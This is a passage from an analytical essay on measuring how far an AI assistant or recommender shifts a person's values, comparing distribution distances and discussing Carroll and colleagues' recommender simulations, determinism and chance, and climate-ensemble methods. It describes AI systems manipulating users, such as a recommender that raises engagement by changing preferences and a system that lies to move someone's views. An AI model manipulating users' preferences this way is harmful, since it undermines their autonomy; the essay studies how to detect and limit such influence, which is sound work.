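For policy B this is half of 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.3. For policy C it is half of 0.5 + 0.5 + 1, or 1, the highest possible value. Total variation is also the largest difference that the policy makes to the probability of any event, which is how Armstrong and Levinstein defined impact. If someone sees one score and has to guess whether it comes from the policy or the baseline, each being equally likely, the best guess is right with probability (1 + total variation)/2. That is 65 per cent for policy B and 100 per cent for policy C.

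But total variation ignores how far apart the scores are. A policy that moved Ines from +1 to +0.9, or from −1 to −0.9, would also get a 1, because none of the old scores would occur.

The *Wasserstein distance* takes into account how far probability moves. If each distribution is a pile of sand along the scale, the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times how far it travels. To get from the baseline to policy B, we move 0.3 of the probability by 2 points, so the distance is 0.6. To get to policy C, we move all of it by 1 point, so the distance is 1. For the policy that changes ±1 to ±0.9, the distance is only 0.1. These distances are easy to interpret because they are in points on Ines's scale.

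The *energy distance* starts from the gap between two random lives and subtracts the variation that exists within each distribution anyway:

2 × E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

Here X′ and Y′ are the scores in a second, independent life under the policy and the baseline, respectively. For policy A, all three averages are 1, so the result is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. For policy B, two independent lives end on opposite sides with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so their average gap is 0.64 and the result is 2 − 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. For policy C, all lives end at the same score, so their average gap is 0 and the result is 2 − 1 − 0 = 1.

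*Energy statistics* (Székely and Rizzo, 2013) uses this definition. A later review, *Energy distance* (Rizzo and Székely, 2016), takes the square root, which would change the row to 0, 0.6 and 1. Either version is zero only if the two distributions are identical. This would no longer be true if we squared the gaps before averaging them, because the measure would then depend only on the averages (*From Kinetic Theory to AI*, 2025), and policy C would get 0 again.

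The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how strongly a life under the policy is evidence that Ines lived under that policy and not under the baseline:

Σ P(s) × ln(P(s)/Q(s))

The unit is the *nat*, and 2.3 nats correspond to odds of about 10 to 1. For policy B, each user provides 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 = 0.19 nats on average, so about a dozen users are enough to reach those odds. For policy C, the divergence is infinite because a single user at 0 proves that the baseline was not in force. Swapping policy B and the baseline gives 0.22 nats instead of 0.19, because the divergence depends on the order of the two distributions.

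These five measures need only the two distributions. The *expected distance between paired lives*, E|X − Y|, also requires a coupling. The last row of the table pairs the lives at random. Since the baseline gives +1 and −1 a probability of 0.5 each, every policy scores 1, even policy C, because 0 is 1 point away from both +1 and −1.

Depending on the coupling, the expected distance can be anything from 0 to 2 for policy A and from 0.6 to 1.4 for policy B, but it is always 1 for policy C. One way to choose a coupling is to give both lives the same chance events. The smallest expected distance for each policy is its Wasserstein distance, as Gibbs and Su explain. Total variation is similarly the smallest possible probability that two paired lives differ. Both measures are 0 for policy A because its lives can be paired with baseline lives so that both lives in each pair have the same score.

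### Averaging before comparing

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a line of research on changing preferences that runs from Carroll and colleagues' work on recommender systems to Kanwal and Tran. The most recent of these definitions is also the simplest. Kanwal and Tran want to limit how far an AI system may move a person's preferences, and they define the gap at time t as

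gap(t) = d(average preference state under the policy, average preference state under the baseline)

where d is some measure of distance. They add up the gaps over the whole period and require that the total stay within a fixed budget. If policy B keeps Ines's average 0.6 above the baseline for ten years, it uses up 6 points of the budget. Policy C uses up none.

They also cap each individual gap. As written, the cap limits the size of the gap at any moment, although they describe it as a limit on the speed of change. With a cap of 0.6, a policy could open a gap of 0.6 overnight or over ten years. To limit speed, the cap would have to apply to how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

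Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave the distance d between preference states open. If a preference state is a list of numbers, they suggest the straight-line distance between the two lists or the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. If it is a set of probabilities, such as how likely the person is to choose each option, they suggest the Wasserstein distance or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If nobody can observe the states, they suggest comparing the choices people would make in a fixed situation.

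None of these options would detect policy C. Suppose that Ines always funds a project for strangers at +1, always funds one for her own community at −1, and is equally likely to choose either at 0. Her chance of choosing the strangers' project is 0.5 when averaged over her baseline lives, and 0.5 in every life under policy C. The formula averages the lives before comparing them, so the distance is zero for any choice of d. Applying the Wasserstein or energy distance to the probabilities of the preference states, instead of to the average state, would solve this.

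### Recommenders and simulated users

Carroll and colleagues (2022) estimated how a recommender would shift users' preferences before anyone deployed it. They described a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u(t), and each item she could choose as another list, x. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives her engagement with the item, written x · u(t). Engagement is high when the item suits her preferences.

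A company's records contain only what it showed each user and what she chose. The researchers trained a neural network on such records to predict a user's next preferences. They assumed a formula for how preferences lead to choices, so they could check the predictions against what the user chose next. To study a new recommender, they let it offer a list of items, simulated the user's choice, updated her preferences, and repeated. Many runs produce a distribution of preference trajectories under a recommender that no real person has used.

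To measure how far a recommender moves people, they compared how much users enjoy their choices with how much they would have enjoyed the same items if they had kept the baseline preferences b(t):

D = Σ E[x(t) · u(t) − x(t) · b(t)]

The two baselines were the user's initial preferences and the preferences she would have developed with random recommendations. D is large if a recommender makes a user enjoy things she would otherwise have found dull.

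All the users were simulated, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. The researchers generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each and trained the network on 7,500 of them. They designed the simulation to create an incentive for manipulation, since users with certain preferences chose more predictably and so were easier to satisfy. The table shows total engagement over a run, judged by three sets of preferences.

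| Recommender trained for | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement scored highest when judged by its users' current preferences, but only because it had changed those preferences. D, measured against random recommendations, is 7.49 + 1.09 = 8.58 for this recommender, 3.70 for the one trained for immediate engagement, and 0.71 for the one with the penalty. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 per cent.

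These figures come from the simulation's true preferences, which would not be available in practice. When the researchers trained and evaluated the long-term recommenders with the learned model instead, it still ranked them correctly. But it greatly overestimated total engagement across the three kinds for the recommender without a penalty, at 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. For the recommender with the penalty, the estimated total of 15.15 was close to the true total of 15.52. Such estimates may therefore be least reliable for the recommenders that most need checking.

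D is not strictly a distance, because it can be negative, and it can be positive even when the recommender has no effect on users' preferences. Measured against the users' initial preferences, the penalised recommender gets 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, because its users would have enjoyed their choices more with the preferences they started with. For the positive case, suppose a user's taste drifts to +1 or −1 by chance, and she always chooses an item that matches it. Her choices then score 1 by her own taste. In separately simulated baseline runs, her taste is equally often +1 and −1, so the same choices score 0 on average. D is therefore 1 at each step even if the policy and the baseline are the same. Independently paired lives have the same problem in the table for Ines.

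Carroll and colleagues called the work a first step and didn't promise that it would apply to real users, whose preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world. They use "preferences" to mean tendencies to choose one item over another at a given moment, which are very different from Ines's views on strangers.

### When whole histories are too detailed

Comparing one year at a time can miss important changes, whichever measure we use. Suppose that under the baseline Ines settles on +1 or −1 at 18, with equal chances, and never changes her mind. Another policy leaves her so unsettled that her score each year is a fresh coin toss. In any year, her chance of being at +1 is 0.5 under either policy, so all five measures that use only the two distributions give zero for every year. Yet under the second policy she changes sides about 11 times by age 40.

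To detect this, we have to compare the probabilities of whole value trajectories, as Carroll and colleagues do in their 2024 paper. They define the *natural* evolution of a person's preferences as the distribution of preference trajectories under a policy where the AI system does nothing. A policy influences the person if it leads to any other distribution. This definition counts the unsettling policy as an influence, but also changes that hardly anyone would care about.

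Suppose that every morning Ines reads either the local news or the foreign news first. Under the baseline, she starts with the foreign news with probability 0.50, and with the assistant this rises to 0.52. Over ten years, or 3,650 mornings, she starts with the foreign news about 1,898 times instead of 1,825, which is about one extra time every seven weeks.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence for a single morning is tiny:

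0.52 × ln(0.52/0.50) + 0.48 × ln(0.48/0.50) = 0.0008 nats

But the divergence adds up over independent events, as Gibbs and Su note. If each morning's choice is independent of the others, the divergence reaches about 2.9 nats after ten years, 15 times the figure for policy B, which changed what Ines cares about.

Total variation also grows, from 0.02 for one morning to about 0.77 for ten years. Only the number of mornings helps tell the two policies apart, because their order adds no information. That number typically varies by about 30 in either direction, so an extra 73 mornings leave little overlap between the two distributions. Someone with ten years of records could correctly identify Ines's policy about 89 per cent of the time. These figures correctly measure how easy the change is to detect, but an easily detected change can still matter very little.

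The Wasserstein distance works better if we choose a suitable distance between histories. If we use the share of time during which two histories differ, the news habit gets 0.02, however many years we include, and the policy that unsettles Ines gets about 0.42. Total variation gives them 0.77 and almost exactly 1, which makes the two look much more alike. But we have to choose the distance between histories, and this one treats all differences on a given day or in a given year as equally important.

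Detailed histories are also hard to compare in practice. A trajectory with one score of +1 or −1 for each year from 18 to 40 can take more than 8 million forms. If all were equally likely, two groups of a thousand people living under the same policy would probably not have a single trajectory in common. A researcher who counted trajectories would then estimate a total variation of 1 between the groups.

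The energy distance avoids this problem because it uses the distances between people's histories and doesn't need any two histories to match. To check whether a result could be due to chance, Rizzo and Székely randomly reassign people to the two groups many times and count how often the reshuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. With ordinary straight-line distances between lists of numbers, the energy distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Székely and Rizzo warn that this may not hold for some other kinds of distance.

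### Deciding which differences count

Another solution is to coarse-grain the histories, comparing only broad classes of them. We could sort Ines's possible ten-year histories into three classes by whether she reads the foreign news first on less than a third of mornings, between one and two thirds, or more than two thirds. Nearly all her histories fall into the middle class with or without the assistant, so total variation drops almost to zero.

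The boundaries between classes matter a great deal, so researchers have reason to fix them before seeing the data. With two classes divided at exactly half, her chance of being in the upper class would be about 0.5 under the baseline and 0.99 with the assistant, and total variation would still be about 0.5. Grouping can lower total variation but can't raise it, because total variation is the largest difference in the probability of any event, and grouping only reduces the number of events to compare.

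For Ines, three summaries of each history might be enough: her score at 40, how many years she spent at +1, and how many times she changed sides. Together they would reveal policies B and C and the policy that unsettles her, and would not reflect what she reads first in the morning. They would also leave out her religion and how much she values money, so someone who cares about those would need to add them.

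An experiment in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) shows how much depends on such choices. The researchers asked 200 American adults to write advice on three dilemmas and to fill in a values questionnaire after each. Before writing about the second dilemma, three quarters discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had instructed to help people think without recommending anything. The rest read a fixed text written by AI. The questionnaire covers 19 values from Schwartz's theory. The researchers combined most of these into four groups, and the groups into a single axis from social focus to personal focus.

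On that axis, the conversations moved people towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, compared with those who only read. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference in averages had almost disappeared. But relative to the readers, people who had talked to a chatbot now differed less from one another, by about 27 per cent of the original spread, which a comparison of averages alone would have missed.

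This is a little like policy C, but much weaker. People became more alike in how strongly they favoured some values over others, but they didn't come to share the same priorities. Part of the difference arose because the readers had become more varied. A study of this size also measures spread less precisely than averages, as Rahman and colleagues point out.

Their axis suits dilemmas such as whether to take a better job in a city where one's partner doesn't want to live. It would be useless for Ines, because both values she is choosing between belong at the social end.

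Rahman and colleagues also had to choose between relative and absolute ratings. In Schwartz's theory, what matters is how important a value is to someone compared with her other values, so they subtracted each person's average rating from her ratings. Measured this way, concern for others fell after the conversations, because people rated the questionnaire's items higher on the whole while their unadjusted ratings of those values hardly changed. Whether they came to care less about others therefore depends on whether we mean relative to their other values or in absolute terms.

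### A large gap can be a good one

A mirror image of policy B, which gives Ines a 0.8 chance of being at −1 instead of +1, gets the same figure as policy B on every measure in the first table. An assistant that raises her chance of being at +1 to 0.8 also gets the same figures, whether it does so by lying to her or by answering her questions honestly.

More detail about the distributions wouldn't help, as an example from Carroll and colleagues shows. Bob hates conspiracy theories until an AI system turns him into a believer, and most people think the system wrongs him. But if the system instead gets Bob to take up exercise, which he dreads at first and then enjoys for as long as he keeps it up, the influence seems welcome, even though every probability and rating is the same. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal description of a case may not be enough to determine what the system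 should do.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight possible goals for an AI system whose users' preferences change, and finds a serious flaw in each. One goal allows the system to please people by their current preferences, but only if it leaves the distribution of their preference trajectories exactly as it would have been without the system. The distance between the two distributions must therefore be zero. In most of the paper's examples, the only optimal policy under this goal is to do nothing. A tutor or a therapy chatbot that met this requirement could hardly do its job.

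Another goal is to serve the preferences the person would have had without the system. This treats the baseline as a guide to what is good for her, which can lead to odd results. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but doesn't pursue it, and would hate it if he became one. A system that served his natural preferences would push him into poetry, and so give him preferences he would never otherwise have had.

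The researchers propose a test that doesn't measure distance. A policy is acceptable if it ranks at least as high as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. The system may change her a great deal, but an objection from any one of her possible selves rules a policy out. In Bob's case, the man who dislikes conspiracy theories would object to any policy that exposes him to them, so the system is not allowed to act. The same is true in the exercise version, because the Bob who dreads exercise objects just as strongly.

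In 2022, Carroll and colleagues had suggested a more modest use for distances. If a recommender would move people much further than the baseline does, its designers should look into why before releasing it. For policy C, the designers might read a sample of conversations to find out whether users reached the compromise after hearing good arguments for both sides, or because the assistant never mentioned any other view.

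## Where the distribution comes from and what it takes as given

Comparing distributions assumes that they exist, and determinism puts this in doubt. If nothing in Ines's life happens by objective chance, the exact state of the world on the morning she first opens the assistant fixes her score at age 40. Given that state, her probability of being at +1 is either 1 or 0. The same is true of any exactly specified life without the assistant.

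If we had to use exact states, comparing distributions would reduce to comparing single lives. Total variation would be 1 if the two lives ended at different scores and 0 otherwise, so a green icon that made her miss a train could count for as much as deliberate manipulation. The proposal therefore needs either a source of spread or a good reason not to use the exact state.

### Chance, ignorance and tiny differences

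One reply is that determinism is false. If some events in quantum physics happen by objective chance, several lives are possible even given the exact state. But this kind of chance doesn't explain most of the odds people rely on. Gallow's *A Subjectivist’s Guide to Deterministic Chance* describes a machine, built by Persi Diaconis and colleagues, that tosses coins so precisely that a coin placed in it heads up lands heads up. If quantum chance were strong enough to give ordinary tosses their fifty-fifty odds, the machine couldn't work. Over 22 years, the effects of quantum events might grow into large differences, but nobody knows how much of the spread in Ines's possible lives comes from them.

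Another reply, that the probabilities describe what someone doesn't know, would make the assistant's effect depend on who was estimating it. Ines's sister might give her a 0.3 chance of being at +1 without the assistant, while a researcher with only a questionnaire gives her 0.5, and both could be reasonable. Gallow points out that a casino accused of using a loaded die could hardly defend itself by saying that nobody knew. The die's odds depend on where its weight is, and people's ignorance can't explain why coins land heads about half the time.

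A third source of spread is averaging over tiny differences in the starting state. We take all the states that differ from the actual one on that morning by less than anyone could notice or control, and ask what share of them lead to +1. If 40 per cent do, her probability is 0.4. This works in a deterministic world, and the answer depends on how lives actually unfold. *Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances* (Myrvold 2010) develops a similar concept of chance for deterministic worlds. But calculating the share this way assumes that each starting state counts equally, and it isn't obvious why it should.

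### Why the starting spread often hardly matters

Henri Poincaré noticed that in some systems, almost any way of weighting the starting states gives the same odds for each outcome. Philosophers call this the *method of arbitrary functions*, because the weighting can be nearly arbitrary.

Gallow illustrates it with a roulette wheel that has 36 pockets of 10 degrees each, alternately black and red. If a croupier spins the wheel at speed V and friction slows it at a constant rate δ, it turns through

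V²/(2δ) degrees

before it stops. The pointer starts at the edge of a black pocket, so black wins if the wheel turns between 0 and 10 degrees, red wins between 10 and 20, and so on. The speed completely determines the colour. But if the wheel makes ten full turns, a change of only about 0.14 per cent in the speed is enough to move the result on by one pocket. No croupier has that much control, so the speeds of many spins cover many black and red bands.

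The table shows what happens if we divide the possible speeds into equal bands that lead alternately to black and red. In one column, all speeds are equally common. In the other two, speeds become steadily more common towards the top or the bottom of the range, and the opposite end has none.

| Number of bands | Chance of red, all speeds equally common | Chance of red, mostly high speeds | Chance of red, mostly low speeds |
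|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 2,048 | 0.5 | 0.5002 | 0.4998 |

With n bands, the last two columns differ from one half by 1/(2n). Mixing creates such bands. Under the doubling rule that stood in for the weather in the butterfly example, the starting numbers that lead to a tornado after ten steps form 1,024 narrow bands, alternating with 1,024 bands that don't. Small changes in when Ines leaves home may affect her life in the same way. If the lives that end at +1 and −1 alternate finely enough, the exact weights we give her possible departure times don't matter.

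Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, calls a process *microconstant* if every small neighbourhood of starting states has the same proportion leading to a given outcome. The outcome's probability is then very close to that proportion, provided the weighting of states is roughly even within each neighbourhood. That condition would fail if a croupier used a machine like Diaconis's to choose only speeds that lead to red.

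Some writers tried to remove this condition by letting the speed go to infinity, where the bands become infinitely thin. Strevens objects that human croupiers don't spin wheels that fast, so what would happen at such speeds is irrelevant to the wheels they do spin. Gallow adds that a wheel spinning at close to the speed of light would vaporise in a thermonuclear explosion before it landed on anything.

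So the wheel alone can't determine the odds. In *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, de Canson (2022) concludes that a system's dynamics can't make probabilities objective. The method is a theorem that turns one set of probabilities into another. If the probabilities of the wheel's starting speeds describe someone's beliefs, so do the resulting probabilities of red, and the same holds for frequencies.

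Strevens supplies what is missing by requiring the actual starting conditions in long series of trials to be smoothly distributed. Gallow instead starts from the degrees of belief a reasonable person could have before seeing any evidence. When the bands are narrow, both approaches give almost the same number, so the disagreement is about what the number means, and a researcher measuring the assistant's effect could leave that question open.

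Strevens doesn't treat every frequency as a probability, though. He imagines a country that has 200 presidents over 800 years, 20 of them named James. Another long run of elections would not be particularly likely to produce 10 per cent Jameses, because nothing about how the country chooses presidents keeps the proportion there. By contrast, further draws from an urn with equal numbers of red and white balls would probably be about half red. If 7 of the 10 people in Ines's class who used the assistant are at +1, the figure of 0.7 is useful only when we have some reason to expect a similar result from other people like them.

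### Upbringing is not like the speed of a wheel

The method fails for facts that change slowly and keep their influence. Suppose that in the life without the assistant, people from outward-looking homes reach +1 with probability 0.9, and people from inward-looking homes with probability 0.1. The overall probability is 0.5 if half the people come from each kind of home, and 0.74 if 80 per cent come from outward-looking homes. Both mixtures are reasonable, but they give different answers.

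This is the first row of the roulette table, with only two wide bands. Small events can change what happens within each band, but they don't move anyone from one childhood to another. Unless the influence of the home fades, the two answers will stay different however long we wait. Averaging can therefore account for details such as when Ines leaves for the station, but anyone who gives a probability for her also has to say which slower-changing facts about her they take as given.

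A slot machine can have two different probabilities of paying out on the same pull, depending on what we take as given. In an example from Gallow, a machine calculates a sequence of numbers from a starting number called a seed, and pays out on about one pull in a thousand. The owners picked six possible seeds at random and rolled a die to choose one. Exactly one of the six makes the machine pay out on the 300th pull. If we consider all possible seeds, the chance of a payout on that pull is 1 in 1,000. If we take the six seeds as given, it is 1 in 6. With 6,000 machines set up like this one, we should expect about 1,000 payouts on the 300th pull, not 6.

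Gallow recommends using the narrowest description available, as long as the frequencies for it reflect a genuine chance. Someone who knows the six seeds should use 1 in 6, and someone who knows how Ines grew up should not give her the average for all 18-year-olds.

### An AI system that reverses two groups

Ignoring upbringing can hide a very large effect. Take equal numbers of people from the two kinds of home, and suppose that an AI system reverses their chances:

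| | Outward-looking homes | Inward-looking homes | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of +1 without the system | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of +1 with the system | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Total variation | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

With 1,000 people from each kind of home, we should expect 1,000 of the 2,000 to be at +1 under either policy. But switching policies lowers the expected number at +1 from 900 to 100 in one group and raises it from 100 to 900 in the other. However we pair the lives under one policy with those under the other, each person has at least a 0.8 chance of ending up on a different side after the switch. Every measure of the difference that uses only the pooled distributions gives zero, and so would a randomised trial of any size if its researchers hadn't asked about people's homes.

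Pooling groups can hide an effect but can't create one. As long as the groups are the same size under both policies, the total variation for everyone together is never larger than the average for the separate groups. Smaller groups can therefore reveal effects that pooling hides, but if we keep splitting them in a deterministic world until we take everything as given, we are left with a path-by-path comparison. Each group is then an exact starting state with a total variation of 0 or 1, and the average is the share of lives that end differently. That share was 0.48 for the green icon in the example where lives mixed completely.

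The distribution can reasonably take as given only the broad facts about a person that were already true when the assistant arrived, such as her family, religion, temperament and home town. Details that mix can be left out, because a broad description of them doesn't change the odds. Nobody learns much about Ines's views at 40 from knowing that she caught the early train on her first day at university. The boundary isn't sharp, since researchers don't know in advance which facts will still matter after 22 years, but they can check by splitting the groups further and seeing whether the odds within them change.

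Taking as given a fact that the assistant can influence can hide the assistant's effect. Suppose a person has a 0.8 chance of being at +1 if she has well-travelled friends at 25, and a 0.2 chance if she doesn't. The assistant changes neither figure, but it raises her chance of having such friends from 0.3 to 0.7. Her overall chance of being at +1 then rises from 0.38 to 0.62. If we compared only people with the same kind of friends at 25, we would find no effect, because we would have taken as given what the assistant changed.

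A comparison should also take the same facts as given on both sides. Park imagines someone who rides a motorcycle to work instead of taking the bus, and arrives safely. Given the exact details of the ride, a safe arrival had a probability of 1. Given only that someone takes the bus, the probability is slightly lower. Comparing the two would lead to the absurd conclusion that the motorcycle made a safe arrival more likely. We would make the same mistake with Ines if we used our knowledge that she is at +1 to give her actual life a probability of 1, and then compared that with a baseline of 0.4. The total variation would be 0.6 for any policy, including the baseline itself.

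### When the baseline is a set of distributions

Even with all the slow facts about Ines fixed, the size of the difference depends on what we compare the assistant with. Suppose that her chance of being at +1 is 0.8 with the assistant, 0.5 with no assistant and 0.7 with a human tutor. The total variation distance is then 0.3 if we compare the assistant with no assistant, and 0.1 if we compare it with the tutor.

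Phrases such as "without the AI" could mean either with no assistant or with the tutor, so they pick out a set of distributions. Nearly all reasonable starting points for a roulette wheel lead to the same probabilities, but nothing about the way lives unfold makes these two baselines agree. We can report the effect as a range from 0.1 to 0.3, but for some assistants the range would include both increases and decreases. For example, an assistant that gave Ines a 0.6 chance of being at +1 would raise that chance by 0.1 compared with no assistant and lower it by 0.1 compared with the tutor.

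Choosing a baseline means choosing which question to answer, so we can't generally avoid the choice by giving each baseline a probability of one half. The combined baseline would then have a 0.6 chance of +1, and this last assistant would have no effect. That is correct if half of the users really would have had tutors without it, for example because a city had planned a lottery for places on a tutoring scheme. Otherwise, the average describes a situation that nobody proposed.

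Sometimes a researcher can know how much the assistant changes a probability without knowing the probability with or without it. Suppose a researcher doesn't know what kind of home Ines comes from. If it is outward-looking, her chance of being at +1 is 0.6 without the assistant and 0.8 with it. If it is inward-looking, the figures are 0.3 and 0.5. The researcher can say only that her chance without the assistant is between 0.3 and 0.6, but the assistant adds 0.2 either way. Gallow similarly suggests that in systems that aren't microconstant, an event can raise the chance of an outcome even if that chance has no definite value within a wide interval.

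### Running one climate model many times

Climate scientists estimate distributions of histories by running the same model many times. Kay, Deser and colleagues (2015), in *The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project*, simulated the climate 30 times from 1920 to 2100, with the same greenhouse gases and other outside influences in every run. They started 28 of the runs from the first run's state at the start of 1920, but changed the air temperatures by about 10^-14 of a degree, the size of a computer's rounding error.

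Within weeks, the simulated atmospheres showed no trace of their starting conditions, and each run had its own weather from then on. But by 2100 every run had warmed by about 5 degrees, with a spread of only 0.4 degrees. Greenhouse gases had a lasting influence on all 30 runs, so averaging the runs makes that influence clear despite the differences in daily weather. The differences between runs show how much the climate varies naturally.

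Comparing two single runs can be misleading, especially over short periods. Kay and colleagues also ran the model for more than 1,000 years under constant 1850 conditions. Even then, some 20-year periods warmed or cooled by as much as 0.2 degrees per decade.

Natural variation matters even more for local events. *Strength in Numbers* (Deser, Lehner and colleagues) compares sets of runs from seven models and looks at July heat records in Dallas. In some runs of a single model, the city breaks its historical records almost continuously from the late 2060s, while in other runs whole decades pass without a broken record, even as late as the 2090s. The paper reports that separating the two kinds of change often takes 10 to 100 runs, depending on what is being measured.

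The same reasoning shows how many of Ines's lives someone would need to simulate. If a computer ran 30 of her lives with the assistant and 30 without it, the estimated difference in her chance of being at +1 would have a standard error of about 0.13. Those 60 lives might be enough to detect an effect of 0.3 but not one of 0.1. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 1,250 lives in each group.

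In a climate model, the starting state of the ocean is the equivalent of upbringing. Past conditions can affect the deep ocean for several thousand years. All 30 of Kay and colleagues' runs began with essentially the same ocean, so the spread between them leaves out the variation that different ocean states would have caused. For slow processes such as changes in sea level, Deser and colleagues suggest starting the runs from very different ocean states instead of changing only the last digits of the air temperature. Similarly, rerunning Ines's life from the age of 18 with tiny changes would show the lives open to her, given her childhood. To learn how the assistant affects 18-year-olds in general, we would need to vary the childhoods too.

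A model's runs can also vary too much or too little. If they vary too much, the observed history will fall within their range even when the model is wrong. Deser and colleagues describe a way to check this with only one real history. They estimate the natural variation in the historical record and rearrange it to create many artificial histories. They test the method by applying it to single runs of a climate model and checking the results against the other runs. For 50-year temperature trends on land, the error was under 20 per cent over most of the globe. Judged by this method, Kay and colleagues' model overstated the natural variation in such trends by up to 50 per cent in parts of western North America and northern Eurasia.

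### Real people and simulated people

Nobody can restart a real person's life, so researchers run trials with many people. A trial can compare the spread of people's values as well as the averages. Rahman and colleagues made both comparisons between people who had talked to a chatbot and people who had only read a text.

A trial measures the spread between people, which may differ from the spread of one person's possible lives. If half of the users end at +1 and half at −1, each user may have had a 0.5 chance of either, or half may have been certain to end at +1 and the other half at −1. The trial would give the same result in both cases. Recording people's upbringing, religion and earlier views helps to tell these possibilities apart, but the records will always miss some differences between people. Runs of a climate model avoid this problem because they all start from almost the same state.

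Trials are also short compared with a life. The AI dialogues about misconceptions in psychology that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed had a follow-up of two months. Forecasting 22 years ahead requires extending such results with a model, and small errors add up. Suppose that people at −1 have a 2 per cent chance of moving to +1 each year, and people at +1 have a 3 per cent chance of moving back. Someone who starts at −1 at age 18 then has a 0.27 chance of being at +1 at 40. If the true yearly chance of moving to +1 is 3 per cent, that figure rises to 0.37, a difference as large as the one between the assistant and the human tutor.

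Language models seem to avoid both problems. A researcher can give a model a description of an 18-year-old, ask it to answer questions as that person would at different ages, and repeat this as often as necessary, with or without a simulated assistant. But the results are useful only if the simulated people vary as much as real ones do.

A simulation with too little variety would distort the comparison, sometimes by making effects look larger. Suppose people's views follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and an assistant moves the average by 0.2. The total variation distance between the distributions with and without the assistant is then about 0.08. If the simulation gets the shift right but has only half the spread, the distance is about 0.16.

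In an extreme case, a simulation always gives the most likely answer. If an assistant lowered the chance of a +1 score from 0.7 to 0.6, the simulation would show no effect, because +1 would still be the most likely. If the chance fell from 0.55 to 0.45, every simulated person would switch from +1 to the opposite score.

Researchers could test for this by adapting the climate scientists' check. They could give a language model people's early answers from a long-running survey, then compare the spread of the later answers it generates with the spread of the real ones. They should make this comparison separately for each group of people with similar backgrounds, because a simulation could match the spread of the whole population by exaggerating the differences between groups, such as religious and non-religious people, while making the people within each group too much alike. The survey also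 must not be in the model's training data, or the model may simply repeat the answers.

### Can a slightly wrong model give useful odds?

Using probabilities deals with uncertainty about the starting state, but not with errors in the model itself. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that even a very small error of this kind can ruin a probability forecast. Their example is a pond of fast-breeding fish. Let r be the number of fish as a fraction of the most that the pond can hold. One forecaster believes that each week's value follows from the last by the rule

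next r = 4r(1 − r)

The true rule is slightly different. Given the same r, the two rules' values for the following week differ by at most 0.005.

Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting values close to the true one and ran them forward under both the true rule and the model's rule. The two resulting distributions overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but almost not at all after eight. A forecaster who knew the true rule but not the exact starting value would still have had useful probabilities, while one who used the model's rule would have been confident of things that did not happen. They conclude that model error is a worse problem than sensitivity to the starting state, and that it threatens the probability forecasts of nonlinear models in general.

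Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, agree that such failures happen. A week or more before Hurricane Sandy reached the United States in 2012, a European weather model accurately predicted that it would hit New York, while an American model predicted that it would head out to sea. But they deny that such failures are normal. Climate modellers find that small changes to a model, such as adjusting its parameters, usually make little difference to the long-run climate it produces.

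Nabergall and colleagues also question the comparison with chaos. In a chaotic system, *almost all* starting states near the true one lead somewhere very different. To make the same claim about models, we would have to measure what share of slightly wrong models make badly wrong predictions, and there is no natural way to do that. They conclude that we have to look at the evidence for each model and each use of it.

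In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) reply that these criticisms fail. They argue that there are limits in principle on the probability forecasts a model can give if it is both slightly wrong and structurally unstable (roughly, if a tiny change to its equations can change the kind of behaviour it produces). The dispute isn't over, but even on the more optimistic view, we can't assume that a model of people's values is reliable just because its equations are nearly right.

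Forecasts of averages over long periods and broad groups are probably safer than detailed ones. The fish forecast failed while both distributions were still concentrated on a few values, and the climate modellers' experience is mostly with long-run patterns. Forecasting how many users will be at +1 in 20 years is more like projecting the climate, while forecasting what Ines will think next spring is more like predicting where a hurricane will land. But a model of values isn't built on anything like the laws of physics, and there are few long records to test it against.

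When the same model estimates both distributions, its errors sometimes cancel out. They did not in simulations by Carroll and colleagues, whose learned model was much less accurate about one recommender than about another. A model that has learned mostly from people who never used an assistant may estimate the baseline well but life with the assistant poorly, and all of that error then becomes part of the measured effect.

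## Where a distribution is not enough: one person's complaint and idealised values

At 40, Ines learns that her assistant has been nudging its users towards giving strangers equal weight. She writes to the company that it changed her, and the company replies with the results of a long trial. At age 40, 80 per cent of people with the assistant were at +1, compared with 50 per cent of people without it. These are the odds of the persuading policy in the comparison of measures, and a regulator would find them informative. But Ines is at +1, as were half of the people without the assistant, so the results don't show whether she would have got there without it.

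### How many people did the assistant change?

Assume for now that everyone has a definite score in the life she didn't lead. Let c be the share of people who are at −1 with the assistant but would have been at +1 without it. The trial gives the totals, and everything else follows from c:

| | +1 without it | −1 without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 with the assistant | 0.5 − c | 0.3 + c | 0.8 |
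| −1 with the assistant | c | 0.2 − c | 0.2 |
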